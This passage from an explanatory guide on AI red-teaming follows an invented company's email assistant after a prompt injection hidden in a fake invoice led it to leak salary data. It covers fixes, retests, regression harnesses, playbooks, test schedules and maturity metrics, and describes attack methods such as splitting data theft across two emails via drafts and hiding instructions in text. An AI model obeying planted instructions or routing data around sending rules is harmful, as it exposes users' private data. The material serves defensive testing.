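When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains updated versions of the agent against it, prioritising attacks that currently work. Its staff also study the records for ways to improve the monitoring, the agent's safety instructions and the safeguards around it. They can put attacks by real criminals through the same process. By December 2025, OpenAI had given all Atlas users an agent retrained in one such round.

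Training against an attacker that keeps inventing new attacks should cause less memorisation than training on ten saved emails. The agent could still learn to resist only this attacker's style and remain weak against other people's. Testing it with attacks from an independent source before and after the update would check for this, but OpenAI published no such comparison. It also gave no success rates, no results for ordinary tasks and no figure for how long a fix takes, so outsiders cannot tell how much the update helped. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

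Outsiders have continued to find successful attacks. In June, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company LayerX had bypassed the guardrails of several AI browsers, including Atlas. One success six months later doesn't show whether such attacks had become harder.

### A fix outside the model

The engineers at the invented company abandon the retraining because it broke too many genuine emails for an uncertain benefit. Their second fix addresses the root cause with a rule in the application's ordinary code. If the assistant has read an outsider's email and searched the rest of the mailbox in the same task, it can't send anything outside the company, and no employee can approve an exception with a click. The assistant can still write a draft for the employee to copy into their own message. For everything else, the approval screen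 now shows the full text.

The change also adds work for employees. An employee who says "find the contract this supplier is asking about and send it" now has to do the last step by hand. In the ordinary-task test, 8 of the 100 tasks need that extra step. The manager who owns the plan decides that this is acceptable.

Before the retest, the owner sets the target of showing with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of new attacks succeed. This takes 299 failed attacks in a row, so the red team plans 300 attempts, using 60 new emails five times each.

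The red team knows about the new rule and tries to get round it. For instance, it might split the theft between two emails. The first makes the assistant save salary figures in a draft, and the second, a day later, makes it send the draft to a "supplier". If this works, the engineers need to extend the rule to cover drafts and start the count again with fresh emails. Suppose they do, and all 300 attempts then fail.

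### Storing the attack as a regression test

A retest shows whether the fix works today. A regression test is meant to catch later mistakes, such as when an engineer who has never heard of the fake invoice rewrites the sending code and accidentally removes the rule.

The model's output varies, so the test has to run each attack enough times to catch an occasional leak. If an unprotected assistant leaks data in 6 percent of attempts, a test that makes one attempt will still pass 94 percent of the time. The test needs 49 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one leak. Checking an earlier step takes fewer attempts. In the original test, the assistant prepared an outside message in 30 of 200 attempts, or 15 percent, so a test that looks for the prepared message needs only 19 attempts for the same chance, and nobody has to play the employee.

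Emails that a model trained on make poor stored attacks for testing that model, because it may still recognise them long after it has become vulnerable to other attacks. The company can add variants from its retests to the stored set once the engineers have seen them, but it should leave out any it is still holding back.

The Agent Security Regression Harness, an early-stage tool from OWASP, runs stored scenarios against an AI agent. Each scenario contains the user's request, the untrusted text that the agent will read, the tools it may and may not use, and the conditions for passing. The agent can fail for calling a forbidden tool, drifting from the user's goal, or sending anything to an address that isn't on an approved list. The last condition suits the email assistant best, because a ban on sending email would fail it for doing its job.

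The tool includes two toy agents for trying out a scenario in which a document contains an instruction to send an email. The vulnerable agent sends the email and fails. The hardened agent treats the document as information, continues with its summary and passes. The toy agents are useful for checking that the tool works, but their results are not evidence about real agents.

By default, the tool reports success to the system that launched it even when an agent fails a test, so an automated release would go ahead unless someone had turned on the option that stops it. A "not run" result, which appears when a scenario includes a check that the tool doesn't support yet, never stops a release. The tool can also evaluate a saved record of an agent's actions, but this only checks whether the conditions catch the attack. The team has to run the current version live to learn anything about it. OWASP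 states that the tool doesn't guarantee that an agent is secure.

### Rewriting the playbook

When the blue team looked up the instructions behind the dismissed alert, it found that the analyst had followed them. The invented entry read:

> Entry 7: Unusual mailbox search by the assistant
>
> 1. Open the alert and read the search terms.
> 2. If the employee could plausibly have wanted this search, close the alert as harmless.
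> 3. If not, ask the employee. Escalate if they deny it.

Plenty of employees have a plausible reason to search for salaries, so step 2 led the analyst straight to the wrong answer. The entry also has no time limit, and it never sends the analyst to the email that set off the search. Here is the new version:

Version 2 of playbook Entry 7 covers an assistant that combines a sensitive search with an outside message. It applies when the alert fires or an employee refuses a message they didn't ask for. Within ten minutes, the responder pauses the assistant's sending for that mailbox, which doesn't require permission. The responder then finds out what the employee asked for, and doesn't close the alert just because the search looks plausible. Next, they open everything the assistant read before the search, including attachments, in the viewer that shows hidden text. If they find instructions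 meant for an AI, they quarantine every copy of the email in the company and check whether the assistant opened any of them. They then check the sending log for data that has already left and, if they find any, start Entry 2 (data breach). Finally, they save the email, the model version and the tool calls, and send them to the red team. The responder closes the alert when the employee confirms the request or the last three steps are complete. The head of the blue team owns the entry, which lists the date of the latest exercise as the date it was last tried.

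Someone should try the new entry before the team relies on it. The red team can send a fake invoice to a test mailbox while an analyst who wasn't at the retrospective works through the steps. If the analyst can't find the viewer that shows hidden text, step 3 needs a link to it. The exercise also shows whether ten minutes is realistic.

The red team's playbook needs a smaller edit. An extra summary kept the alert from firing, so the entry on indirect prompt injection should include a test that puts a harmless step in the middle of an attack.

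Playbooks tend to grow until nobody reads them, so teams also need to remove entries. They can remove an entry if the company drops the feature it covers, or if another entry now includes the same steps. A year without an alert isn't a good enough reason, because the alert may have stopped working. The blue team should first trigger the alert deliberately and check that it arrives. It's best to archive the old text with the date and reason for its removal, and to keep the regression test running, since this takes little effort and companies sometimes bring back features they removed.

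### Closing the finding

A passed deadline or an engineer's message that the work is finished doesn't show that the work succeeded. In its guidance on the plan, the ECB asks for an expected completion date for each measure but doesn't mention a retest. OWASP's *AI security testing* includes a retest after the repair, which is the better model for AI because a fix can be complete and carefully made but still ineffective.

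Someone other than the person who built the fix should close the finding. In the invented company, the red team confirms the results, and the manager responsible for the assistant's risks accepts what remains. The closing record puts the two attempts side by side:

| Check | Retrained model | Original model with the new sending rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded attacks that succeeded | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
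| New variants that succeeded | 9 of 150 (6%) | 0 of 300 (a true rate of up to about 1%) |
| Everyday tasks completed | 95 of 100 | 96 of 100, 8 of them with an extra step |
| Harmless lookalikes handled correctly | 31 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Leaks without an alert that now raise one | Not tested | 9 of 9 |
| Decision | Keep open | Close |

The record should also include the version numbers of the model, the prompts and the sending rule, because the decision applies only to that combination. If the company decides to let the assistant send contracts to suppliers by itself again, the owner should reopen the finding before the feature goes live.

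## How do the results decide when and what to test next?

The invented company closed its email finding after 300 attacks on one version of the assistant failed. That evidence becomes less reliable once the supplier replaces the model, an engineer connects a new tool or an attacker thinks of a new method. The company therefore needs a *cadence*, a rule for how often tests run and which events trigger an extra one.

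### Dates, events and continuous tests

Tests on fixed dates can catch changes that nobody announces, such as a slowly growing collection of documents or a new attack technique published elsewhere. Fixed dates also help a company book testers in advance and ensure that a busy team tests even when nothing seems wrong. But if an engineer introduces a flaw the day after a quarterly test, almost three months will pass before anyone looks for it.

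Event tests follow a specific change, such as a new model, a rewritten system prompt or wider permissions. An incident at another company with a similar product is also a good reason to test. The testers know where to look, so they can often find a flaw before users do. But somebody has to notice the event and tell the testers. A supplier may replace a model without telling the company, and a new attack technique can appear without any change inside the company that would trigger a test.

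In continuous testing, software runs stored attacks every night or against every new version. This catches old weaknesses that have returned, with little effort. Microsoft's RAMPART tool supports this by turning red-team findings into repeatable tests, according to SecurityBrief Asia. Stored attacks mostly miss weaknesses that nobody has found yet. Software can also invent attacks, as OpenAI's automated attacker for Atlas does, but building such an attacker takes far more work. In January 2025, SC Media reported that Microsoft's AI red team valued automation for its scale but still needed people for expert knowledge and an understanding of other cultures. Automated attackers have improved greatly since then, but people still have to decide which outcomes would be harmful.

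A nightly test can also reveal a change that nobody announced. In the invented company's first test, the assistant prepared an outside message in 15 percent of attempts. Suppose it still tries to send one at that rate when it reads the stored emails, but the new rule blocks the message. A nightly run of 19 attempts would then produce eight or more blocked messages on only about one night in 250. If a run does produce that many, the engineers should ask the supplier whether the model has changed.

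Most companies need all three kinds of test, because each leaves a gap that another can partly fill.

### Microsoft's starting point

Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* suggests testing high-risk AI agents every quarter and lower-risk agents twice a year, as a starting point. Companies should add tests after significant changes, such as a model upgrade or a new tool connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link models to tools. An agent that changes often needs more frequent tests than a stable one.

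Risk affects how deeply to test as well as when. Microsoft contrasts an internal agent, which answers common questions from a fixed set of documents, with a customer-facing agent that can start financial transactions. The email assistant can't move money, but it belongs in the high-risk group because it reads messages from strangers, searches private mailboxes and sends email.

Microsoft advises companies to repeat the original attacks in each round of testing, add any new ones, and compare the results with earlier rounds. If an agent withstood every attack at launch but fails new ones after a model update, Microsoft calls this a security regression. That may be wrong, because the old model might have failed the new attacks too. The company should run them on both versions before blaming the update. The agent needs fixing either way, but going back to the old model helps only if the update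 caused the problem.

The intervals seem sensible, but Microsoft gives no measurements to support them. It also sells the software it recommends for scheduling the tests. Microsoft mainly uses "test" to mean an automated scan in a controlled environment, which is much less extensive than the two-week engagement at the invented company.

### Why banks can wait three years

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (available on EUR-Lex) requires some financial firms to run threat-led penetration tests at least every three years, though their supervisor can ask for more or less frequent tests. Microsoft's three-month interval is much shorter, but it applies to a very different kind of test.

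A Microsoft scan tests one agent and doesn't affect its users. A threat-led test covers a whole firm, including its people and procedures. The European Commission warns that attacking live systems could crash critical ones or destroy data. Researchers typically spend about four weeks studying the firm's likely attackers before the attacks begin. This research, the attacks, the joint review and the remediation plan can easily take eight months, not counting the initial planning, so no firm could run such a test every quarter. The FMA, Austria's financial regulator, calls these tests "very resource-intensive" in its *DORA* guidance.

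Between deep tests, the law requires all but the smallest firms to run appropriate tests at least once a year on all systems that support critical or important functions. The institutions that clear and settle trades must also check for vulnerabilities before they deploy or redeploy software for those functions. The FMA lists major changes, upgrades and incidents as reasons for extra tests. The financial rules therefore combine a rare, deep test with cheaper and more frequent ones, and an AI company can do the same even if it chooses shorter intervals.

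According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, a threat-led test that a large bank runs voluntarily doesn't count towards the three-year cycle of compulsory tests. This stops banks from postponing the compulsory test by arranging their own, but it also gives them less reason to test voluntarily.

### What AI developers have agreed to repeat

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on models that could cause very large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers can choose to sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The code doesn't cover products such as the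 email assistant, but its mix of dates and events is a useful model for deciding when to test.

Signatories run light evaluations, which may be automated, at trigger points they choose, such as a stage of development or an amount of computing power. They do a full risk assessment before releasing a model in the EU. They must do another if they have good reason to think their case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Such reasons include further training, access to more tools, a near miss involving a similar model, and new evidence that earlier evaluations were misleading. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

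A developer must also update the risk report for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. It can also reuse earlier results that still apply, so it doesn't always have to repeat every test for a new report.

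The code is less exact about tests of a developer's own security, calling for "frequent red-teaming" without specifying how often. According to the code, the European Commission considers at least 20 business days appropriate for designing, running and analysing most model evaluations, which limits how often one team can do them properly.

Developers' policies also combine regular and continuous work. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. In the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company also plans to keep assessing the threat from *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It uses red-teaming, intelligence about attackers and *bug bounties*, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. A bounty keeps human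 attackers at work between engagements, so it can find new weaknesses that stored attacks would miss.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for meeting legal requirements in California and the EU. The company describes evaluations before deployment and says it may assess risks again afterwards. It treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people may later find better ways to draw them out.

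A deadline for a report doesn't necessarily require a new attack test, so the email company can't use any of these promises to decide when to bring back its red team. Microsoft's quarterly interval is the closest fit, and we can work out what it achieves with simple arithmetic.

### How long does a new weakness stay hidden?

Suppose a company tests every T days, and each test has the same probability, d, of finding a particular weakness. If the weakness appears at a random moment, the next test is T/2 days away on average. If the tests are independent, the company needs an average of 1/d tests to find the weakness. The first comes after T/2 days, and each of the other 1/d − 1 adds T days:

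expected delay = T/2 + T × (1/d − 1) = T × (1/d − 1/2)

With a test every 90 days, the expected delay in finding a weakness is 45 days if every test finds it and 135 days if each test has a 50 percent chance of finding it. At 50 percent, four tests in a row miss one in sixteen weaknesses, which then stay hidden for at least nine months.

| Time between tests | Chance that each test finds the weakness | Expected delay |
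|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10% | 285 days |
| 90 days | 50% | 135 days |
| 90 days | 100% | 45 days |
| 180 days | 80% | 135 days |
| 365 days | 90% | 223 days |

The weak monthly test does worse than the strong annual one, despite running twelve times as often. A weekly test would need to find the weakness just over 5 percent of the time to match the quarterly test at 50 percent. Banks need their annual tests because, by the same formula, even a perfect test every three years would leave a new weakness hidden for a year and a half on average.

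#### Where the formula goes wrong

The assumption that tests are independent is the least realistic. If the same people send the same kinds of email each quarter, they will probably keep missing the same things. Suppose a nightly test always catches half of all new weaknesses and never catches the rest. Its average detection rate is 50 percent, which gives a delay of a day and a half in the formula, but half the weaknesses will stay hidden however often the test runs. New attack classes or new testers might find them.

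Many weaknesses in AI systems arrive with a planned change, so event tests, which are run when such a change happens, are particularly valuable. Suppose a model upgrade introduces a flaw halfway through the quarter, and each test has a 50 percent chance of finding it. If the company runs an extra test that day and keeps its quarterly tests on their usual dates, the expected delay before the flaw is found falls from 135 days to about 68. If it postpones the next quarterly test until 90 days after the extra one, the expected delay is 90 days, so an extra test works better when the regular dates stay fixed.

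It's also hard to know d. A company can estimate it by putting some old flaws back into a test copy without telling the red team. If the testers find three of six, the estimate is 50 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 19 to 81 percent. With quarterly tests, the expected delay could then be anywhere from 66 to 435 days. Old flaws may also be easier to find than unfamiliar ones. So the formula is better for comparing schedules than for predicting when a company will find its next weakness.

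Finally, the formula covers only the time until somebody finds the weakness, but users remain exposed until there is a stopgap or a fix. A company that takes four months to fix a weakness may gain more from faster fixes than from faster tests.

### From a result to a schedule

At the end of a retrospective, the teams can use the results to change the calendar. These rules are a reasonable starting point:

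| Result | When to test next | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| A fix failed its retest | As soon as the next fix is ready | New variants of the attack, with the stopgap still in place for users |
| A repaired weakness returned | Right after the new repair, then before every release | The weakness, and other repairs that the same change could have undone |
| The red team never tried a planned attack class | At the start of the next engagement, or within weeks if the possible harm is serious | That class, with enough time for an adequate trial |
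| The system is getting a new tool or permission | Before release | Ways for a stranger's text to reach the new tool |
| Several tests in a row found nothing | On the usual date | Old flaws put back deliberately, followed by attacks from new testers |

A weakness that returns is also evidence about how the company makes changes. If a rewrite of the sending code removes the rule that stopped the leaks, the engineers have to restore it and should also add "any change to the sending code" to the list of events that trigger a test. Otherwise, the next rewrite could remove the rule again.

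Clean results are easy to overrate. If a weakness existed all year while the company ran four tests, each with a 50 percent chance of finding it, all four would miss it about 6 percent of the time, so four clean results would be fairly reassuring. If each test had only a 10 percent chance, all four would miss it about 66 percent of the time, and clean results would provide almost no reassurance. This is why the recommendation in the table is to check that the test can still find a flaw before drawing any conclusion.

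Several rows can apply at once, and there may not be enough testers to cover them all. It makes sense to start with weaknesses that attackers could exploit today. Testing a tool that the company hasn't released yet can usually wait, as long as the company doesn't release it before the test.

### The email assistant's next two quarters

The invented company has closed its main finding, but the red team never tested the poisoned shared documents. Nobody has tried calendar invitations either, or attacks in which the assistant persuades an employee to approve something harmful. The supplier plans to replace the model in week 7. The product team wants the assistant to send contracts to suppliers by itself again from week 20, which would require loosening the rule that closed the finding.

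The company can afford 35 days of testers' time over the next 26 weeks. It keeps 5 in reserve and plans the rest like this:

| When | Test | Reason | Tester-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every night and before each release | Stored attacks and a few ordinary tasks | Catch returned weaknesses and unannounced changes | Automated |
| Week 2 | Malicious text in shared documents | The first engagement ran out of time | 5 |
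| Week 6 | Old and new attacks on the supplier's next model, plus the full set of ordinary tasks | The model changes in week 7 | 2 |
| Week 13 | Calendar invitations, misleading approval requests and new email attacks | Quarterly date | 10 |
| Week 18 | Attempts to misuse contract sending | The new feature is due in week 20 | 3 |
| Week 26 | An open-ended attack by different testers, and a repeat of part of the week 13 test | Quarterly date | 10 |

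The shared documents come first because the assistant already reads them whenever it drafts a reply, so attackers could already exploit any weakness there. Waiting until week 13 would leave that route untested for almost three more months. The testers need five days because they have to try several kinds of document and adapt to what they see.

In week 6, the company runs the same attacks on the current model and its replacement. If the new model leaks data more often, the company can ask the supplier to keep the old model available while the engineers respond. If the supplier refuses, the company can switch off outside sending on the day of the change, a decision that is much easier to make in week 6 than after the switch.

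Before the test in week 18, the owner reopens the email finding because the contract-sending feature loosens the rule that closed it. Three days may be too few if the testers find a way to send something other than a contract. The reserve could pay for a retest, but the feature should wait if the money runs out.

Part of the week 26 engagement repeats earlier testing under the conditions of the week 13 test, so the company can compare the two results. The new testers aren't told to keep to those conditions, because their job is to find what the first team overlooked. The company reports their results separately.

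The company should revise the test plan as results come in. If the shared documents leak salary data in week 2, it should use the reserve to retest the fix and postpone testing the calendar invitations. If the supplier delays its model by a month, the company should delay the week 6 test too, but keep the quarterly engagement in week 13.

### When to test less often

A longer interval between tests can be better if it allows a stronger test. In the table of delays, a test every 180 days with an 80 percent chance of finding a weakness has the same expected delay as a quarterly test with a 50 percent chance. The company should therefore combine two short engagements into one long one if that raises the chance above 80 percent. The nightly tests and event tests would have to continue, because a flaw that appears just after a half-yearly test has longer to do damage before the next one.

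How often to test also depends on what testing costs. Suppose the company expects one serious new weakness a year, and each day it stays hidden costs an average of 100 euros. If each test has a 50 percent chance of detecting the weakness, moving from quarterly to half-yearly tests adds 135 days to the expected delay in finding it, which costs 13,500 euros. If a test costs 15,000 euros, running two fewer saves 30,000 euros a year, so the longer interval is worth it. At 500 euros a day, the extra delay would cost 67,500 euros, and the company should keep testing every quarter. These figures are invented, and real estimates of the daily loss will be rough, but doing the calculation at least requires people to state their assumptions.

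A company can also reasonably test a system less often if the system rarely changes and can do little harm, provided that earlier tests were strong enough for their clean results to be meaningful. For example, if the invented company had a second assistant that answered questions about the canteen menu and couldn't read email or use tools, testing it twice a year would be plenty. The company could also skip a broad engagement for the email assistant if the engineers were still repairing serious findings from the last one. New findings wouldn't speed up the repairs, and the testers could spend the time on retests instead.

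Whoever approves a longer interval between tests should write down the reason and what would make it invalid. If the canteen assistant becomes able to charge meals to employees' accounts, the old reason no longer applies, and the company should test the assistant before that feature goes live.

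## What do the results say about a programme's maturity?

After two quarters of testing, the invented company's directors will probably ask how good the company is at testing and fixing its systems. Many organisations answer this question with a *maturity assessment*, which grades how reliably they carry out a practice. A high grade for retesting, for example, means that the company routinely retests its fixes, even when the engineer who cares most about it is away.

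A programme's maturity is better evidence of how well a company will cope with its next weakness than of how many weaknesses it has now. A company with a high grade could retest every fix for years and still have a weakness that nobody has looked for. The canteen assistant might be safe even in a company that has never tested anything, because it can do so little.

One example is also not enough to show that a practice is reliable. Even a company that retested ten fixes out of ten might normally skip about one in four, because a company that retests 74 percent of its fixes has a 5 percent chance of retesting ten in a row. The closed email finding shows that the invented company can follow a fix through to a retest, but not that it usually does.

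### Twelve categories and five levels

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) grades a company's whole programme for securing its use of AI on five levels: Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Capable and Efficient. Its twelve categories include governance, security monitoring, application security, data security and incident response. The alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, warns that the model doesn't show whether any particular AI project is secure.

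At Level 1, a company has no AI-specific capabilities, so there is nothing to measure. From Level 2 upwards, each category has one to three *control objectives* per level, which are sample practices that the alliance chose because they help distinguish one level from the next. A company that meets one is "likely at or near" that level. The alliance advises most companies not to aim for Level 5 in most categories, because the last step is expensive and often reduces risk only slightly. It considers Level 3 or 4 a reasonable target for many.

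The levels are still somewhat provisional. *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (Mogull, 2026) reports that the overall structure drew more than 600 public comments, but that the control objectives had not been publicly reviewed when the alliance released them in May.

None of the twelve categories is devoted to red-teaming, so one retrospective can provide evidence for several of them. In the invented company, the new approval screen belongs under application security, the wider alert rule under security monitoring, and the rewritten playbook entry under incident response. The company may well be at a different maturity level in each.

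The alliance sets out more detailed requirements for testing and repair in a companion catalogue, which has 247 control objectives in 18 domains. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) tells auditors what to check at a company that builds AI applications. Among other things, they should:

- look for records of red-teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists;
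- check that each finding has a repair plan with an owner, a status, timestamps and evidence of completion;
- confirm that someone verified the fixes after deployment;
- review how lessons from repairs changed development and policy.

A good retrospective produces most of this. The word "verified" is the weak point, because the guidelines don't say that verification must use new attacks. The retrained email assistant stopped all 50 repeats of the recorded emails, and a lenient auditor could have accepted that as verification.

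### Scores that need documents

*SANS AI Security Maturity Model™ eBook* (Cochran, 2026) presents a five-stage model from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Its three "pillars" are protecting AI systems, using AI for security work, and governing AI. In the accompanying questionnaire, *How mature is your AI security posture?* (SANS Institute, 2026), a company scores itself from 0 to 5 on each of 15 questions. If it can describe a practice but can't point to a document, policy or metric, it should give itself no more than 2.

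The cap is a good defence against overly optimistic answers. SANS Institute (2026) argues that a 30-person company genuinely at Stage 2 is more secure than a large one that claims Stage 3 without documents. However, a score of 2 can mean either a modest practice or a good one that nobody wrote down.

The overall result also can't be more than one stage above the governance score or more than one stage above the lowest of the three pillar scores. Suppose a company scores 4 for protection, 4 for governance and 1 for using AI in its own security work. With the default weights of 35, 35 and 30 percent, its average is 3.1, but the cap reduces the result to 2. Its red-teaming may still be excellent, so the answer to the question on testing is a better guide to its testing than the overall stage.

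Here are three of the scores for that question, with evidence that the invented company could offer for each:

| Score | What SANS asks for | Evidence the company would need |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary penetration tests include AI systems but don't test them deeply | A description is enough, though a test report with the assistant in its scope would be better |
| 3 | Basic imitation of attackers, with defences mapped to MITRE's catalogue of techniques | The red team's report and logs, and a table matching each control to the techniques it should stop |
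| 4 | A dedicated AI red-team programme, automated attacks in the release process, and coverage of whole attacks from start to finish | A standing team and budget, results from the tests before each release, and a coverage table without gaps |

The company could justify a maturity rating of 3 once it has drawn up the table of controls. It already runs stored attacks before each release, but a 4 would be a little too high because it hires testers for single engagements and has left some attack classes untested.

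No score on this question depends on what happened to the findings, so a company with a dedicated red team could give itself a 4 even if nobody read the team's reports. The question on incident response comes closer to measuring follow-up, since a 4 requires the company to track how quickly it detects and responds to AI incidents, and a 5 requires continuous learning from them. A company that uses the questionnaire could add its own condition, such as a passed retest for every serious finding it closed in the past year.

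OWASP based its AI Maturity Assessment on an older model for grading software security. Cyber Compliance Watch lists eight domains, each with three levels. According to Security Careers Help, security testing comes under verification and defect management under implementation, and every domain has two streams, "Create & Promote" and "Measure & Improve". Retrospective results fit most naturally into the second stream, although the headings don't require a joint review. Tripwire explains that companies can choose between a short questionnaire and an evidence-based audit. The audit is better here because it gives the company a reason to produce its records.

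### Matching records to claims

The alliance's auditing guidelines call for more of a retrospective's outputs than the SANS questionnaire does:

| Record | Claim it supports | Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines | SANS questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay notes | Attackers and defenders learn from tests together | Partly, through notes on incident-response exercises | Not required |
| Closed findings | The company repairs what its tests find | Required, with owners and dates | Not required, though a 3 needs AI risks on a risk register |
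| Passed retests | The repairs work | Required, but not with new attacks | Not required |
| Revised playbooks | Lessons change how people respond | Required after exercises | A 3 needs AI-specific procedures, but not revisions |
| Kept schedules | Tests happen when they should | Required at least yearly and after significant changes | A 4 needs automated tests in the release process |

Any of these records can overstate a programme's maturity. The company should keep an edited playbook with the notes from the exercise in which an analyst followed the new steps, because the edit alone doesn't show that anyone has used them. Many completed tests are weak evidence of maturity if the tests were easy.

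The file should include failures as well as passes. The invented company's failed retest is some of its best evidence of maturity, because it shows that the company will keep a finding open when the result is unwelcome. An assessor who sees only passes should ask what happened to the failures.

Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* offers a rule for any of these models. For each claim, the company writes down the record that would prove it and the person who could produce that record within one business day. If there is no such record, the company leaves the score blank. Cycode also cites survey data in which 90 percent of organisations claimed to have visibility of their AI use, while 59 percent confirmed or suspected that staff were using unapproved AI. Cycode sells software that collects this kind of evidence, so it has an interest in the argument, but the rule takes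 little effort to follow.

The Cloud Security Alliance considers it reasonable to reassess maturity every year, with quarterly checks on the most important gaps at larger or riskier programmes. It makes sense for a company that holds retrospectives to update its records after every engagement and grade its maturity once a year.

### Five useful measures

Levels are too coarse to show whether a programme improved between spring and autumn. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* suggests tracking the rate at which testers discover weaknesses, the time to detection, coverage, the false-positive rate and the effectiveness of repairs. It left thresholds and advice on interpretation for a later version. For a programme built around retrospectives, it helps to split the effectiveness of repairs into three parts, which gives these five measures:

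| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Attack classes and system parts that had an adequate trial, divided by all the relevant ones |
| Time to detection | Time from the start of an attack until a defender recognises it |
| Time to a verified fix | Time from agreeing a finding until a fix passes its retest |
| Retest pass rate | Fixes that pass their first retest, divided by all fixes retested |
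| Return rate | Closed weaknesses that reappear within a set period, divided by all those the company checked again |

Measures of maturity can mislead. The invented company's first engagement covered two of three planned attack classes, or 67 percent. The teams later thought of two more classes, calendar invitations and misleading approval requests, which reduced coverage to 40 percent. Nothing had got worse, and the lower figure was more accurate because it included the classes missing from the original plan. A report should therefore list the attack classes along with the percentage.

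Average detection time leaves out the attacks that nobody detected. Suppose analysts recognised 3 of the 12 leaks, after five minutes on average, and missed the other nine. With the new alert rule, they recognise all 12, but the extra nine take 20 minutes each. The average rises from 5 minutes to about 16, although they no longer miss any leaks. The share of leaks recognised within half an hour is a better measure, and it rises from 25 to 100 percent.

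Repair times depend on which event counts as the end of the repair. If the engineers finished retraining the model on day 10, but the first fix to pass a retest was the sending rule on day 26, the time to a verified fix is 26 days. An average over closed findings leaves out those still open, so the company should also report the age of its oldest open finding.

The retest pass rate depends heavily on which attacks the retest includes. If the company had retested with only the recorded emails, both of its fixes would have passed, a rate of 100 percent. The retrained model failed on the new variants, which cut the rate to 50 percent. The rate will probably fall when a company starts including new variants in its retests.

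The return rate should include only weaknesses that the company has checked again. Suppose it has closed ten weaknesses, has regression tests for eight, and finds that one has returned. The rate is one in eight, because nobody knows whether the other two have returned. With so few cases, the 95 percent interval runs from about 2 to 47 percent, which is far too wide to show a trend.

Another possible measure is *time-to-bypass*, which is how long an attacker needs to get past a defence. It appears in guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that myctrl.tools reproduces. It is easy to explain to directors, but a longer time can mean either a stronger defence or a less skilled red team.

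### Why fewer findings can mislead

Suppose the company's autumn engagement produces four findings, compared with eight in the spring. People will want to credit the defences, but the number of findings depends on three things:

expected findings = weaknesses present × share within the test's scope × chance of finding each one

The same drop from eight to four could come from a change in any of them:

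| | Weaknesses present | Share in scope | Chance of finding each | Expected findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 20 | 80% | 50% | 8 |
| Autumn, better defences | 10 | 80% | 50% | 4 |
| Autumn, weaker test | 20 | 80% | 25% | 4 |
| Autumn, narrower scope | 20 | 40% | 50% | 4 |

The difference could also be luck. If each of the 12 findings had been equally likely to turn up in either engagement, the autumn one would have had four or fewer about 19 percent of the time.

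The company can't observe the number of weaknesses directly, but it can check the other two factors. It can use the coverage list to see whether the scope shrank, and it can put old flaws back into a test copy to see whether the red team still finds them as often as before. If the scope and the red team's detection rate are both steady, and the spring attacks succeed less often when repeated under the same conditions, better defences are the most likely explanation.

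A company may also double its findings without any change to its system, because it hired better testers or tested its shared documents for the first time. Directors who treat the increase as a failure give the next manager a reason to commission an easier test.

### When a measure becomes a target

Once pay or a budget depends on a number, people find ways to improve the number that do nothing for security. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Most of the ways are undramatic, and the people involved may not think of them as cheating:

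- Coverage improves if the team merges two attack classes or drops a difficult one from the list.
- Detection gets faster if someone mentions to the analysts which week the red team is coming.
- Repair times fall if the company closes a stubborn finding as an accepted risk, or closes it and opens a new one with a slightly different title.
- The retest pass rate rises if the engineers have already seen the retest.
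- The return rate falls if somebody deletes a regression test that keeps failing.

Measures of activity are even easier to inflate. OWASP's guide lists sample metrics for showing a red team's value to the company, including the number of tests completed each week and the total number of tokens (pieces of text) processed. A red team could raise both by sending the same request for salary data a thousand times.

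Maturity levels can become targets too. The Cloud Security Alliance encourages companies to set goals such as reaching Level 4 in security monitoring within 12 months. It also lets them replace a control objective with one that suits them better, if the replacement represents the same level. That flexibility is sensible, since a small software company and a global bank work very differently. But a manager with a month left to reach Level 4 has a reason to choose an easier objective, so someone else should judge whether the replacement is equally demanding.

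If the company runs the same attacks under the same conditions every quarter, nobody can improve the result by making the tests easier. Defences can still overfit to those attacks, so the company also needs held-back attacks and should report the two results separately.

Outside review helps because neither kind of test prevents someone from reclassifying a finding or shrinking the scope. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines call for an independent assessment at least once a year. OWASP recommends external red-teaming and audits, and suggests that a multidisciplinary advisory group review the metrics and their thresholds. The CMMI Institute goes further with an AI maturity model that includes formal appraisals and certified lead appraisers, according to *CMMI launches AI maturity model for governance teams* (Salivio, 2026). The model covers much more of AI governance than security testing,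 and a certificate still depends on which records the appraiser chooses to examine.

Even a small outside check can be effective. Suppose the invented company has closed 20 findings, but 4 of the fixes don't work. A reviewer who picks 5 findings at random and repeats their retests with new attacks has about a 72 percent chance of picking at least one with a bad fix. The reviewer has to choose the sample, because the company would choose the fixes it is most confident in.

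## Do retrospectives improve security, and why do some fail?

The invented company's records can show that it holds retrospectives and acts on them, but not how safe the assistant would have been without them. The strongest evidence that retrospectives help comes from other fields, mainly military and medical training. Security researchers know more about why organisations fail to learn than about how much a good review achieves.

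### What studies of debriefing found

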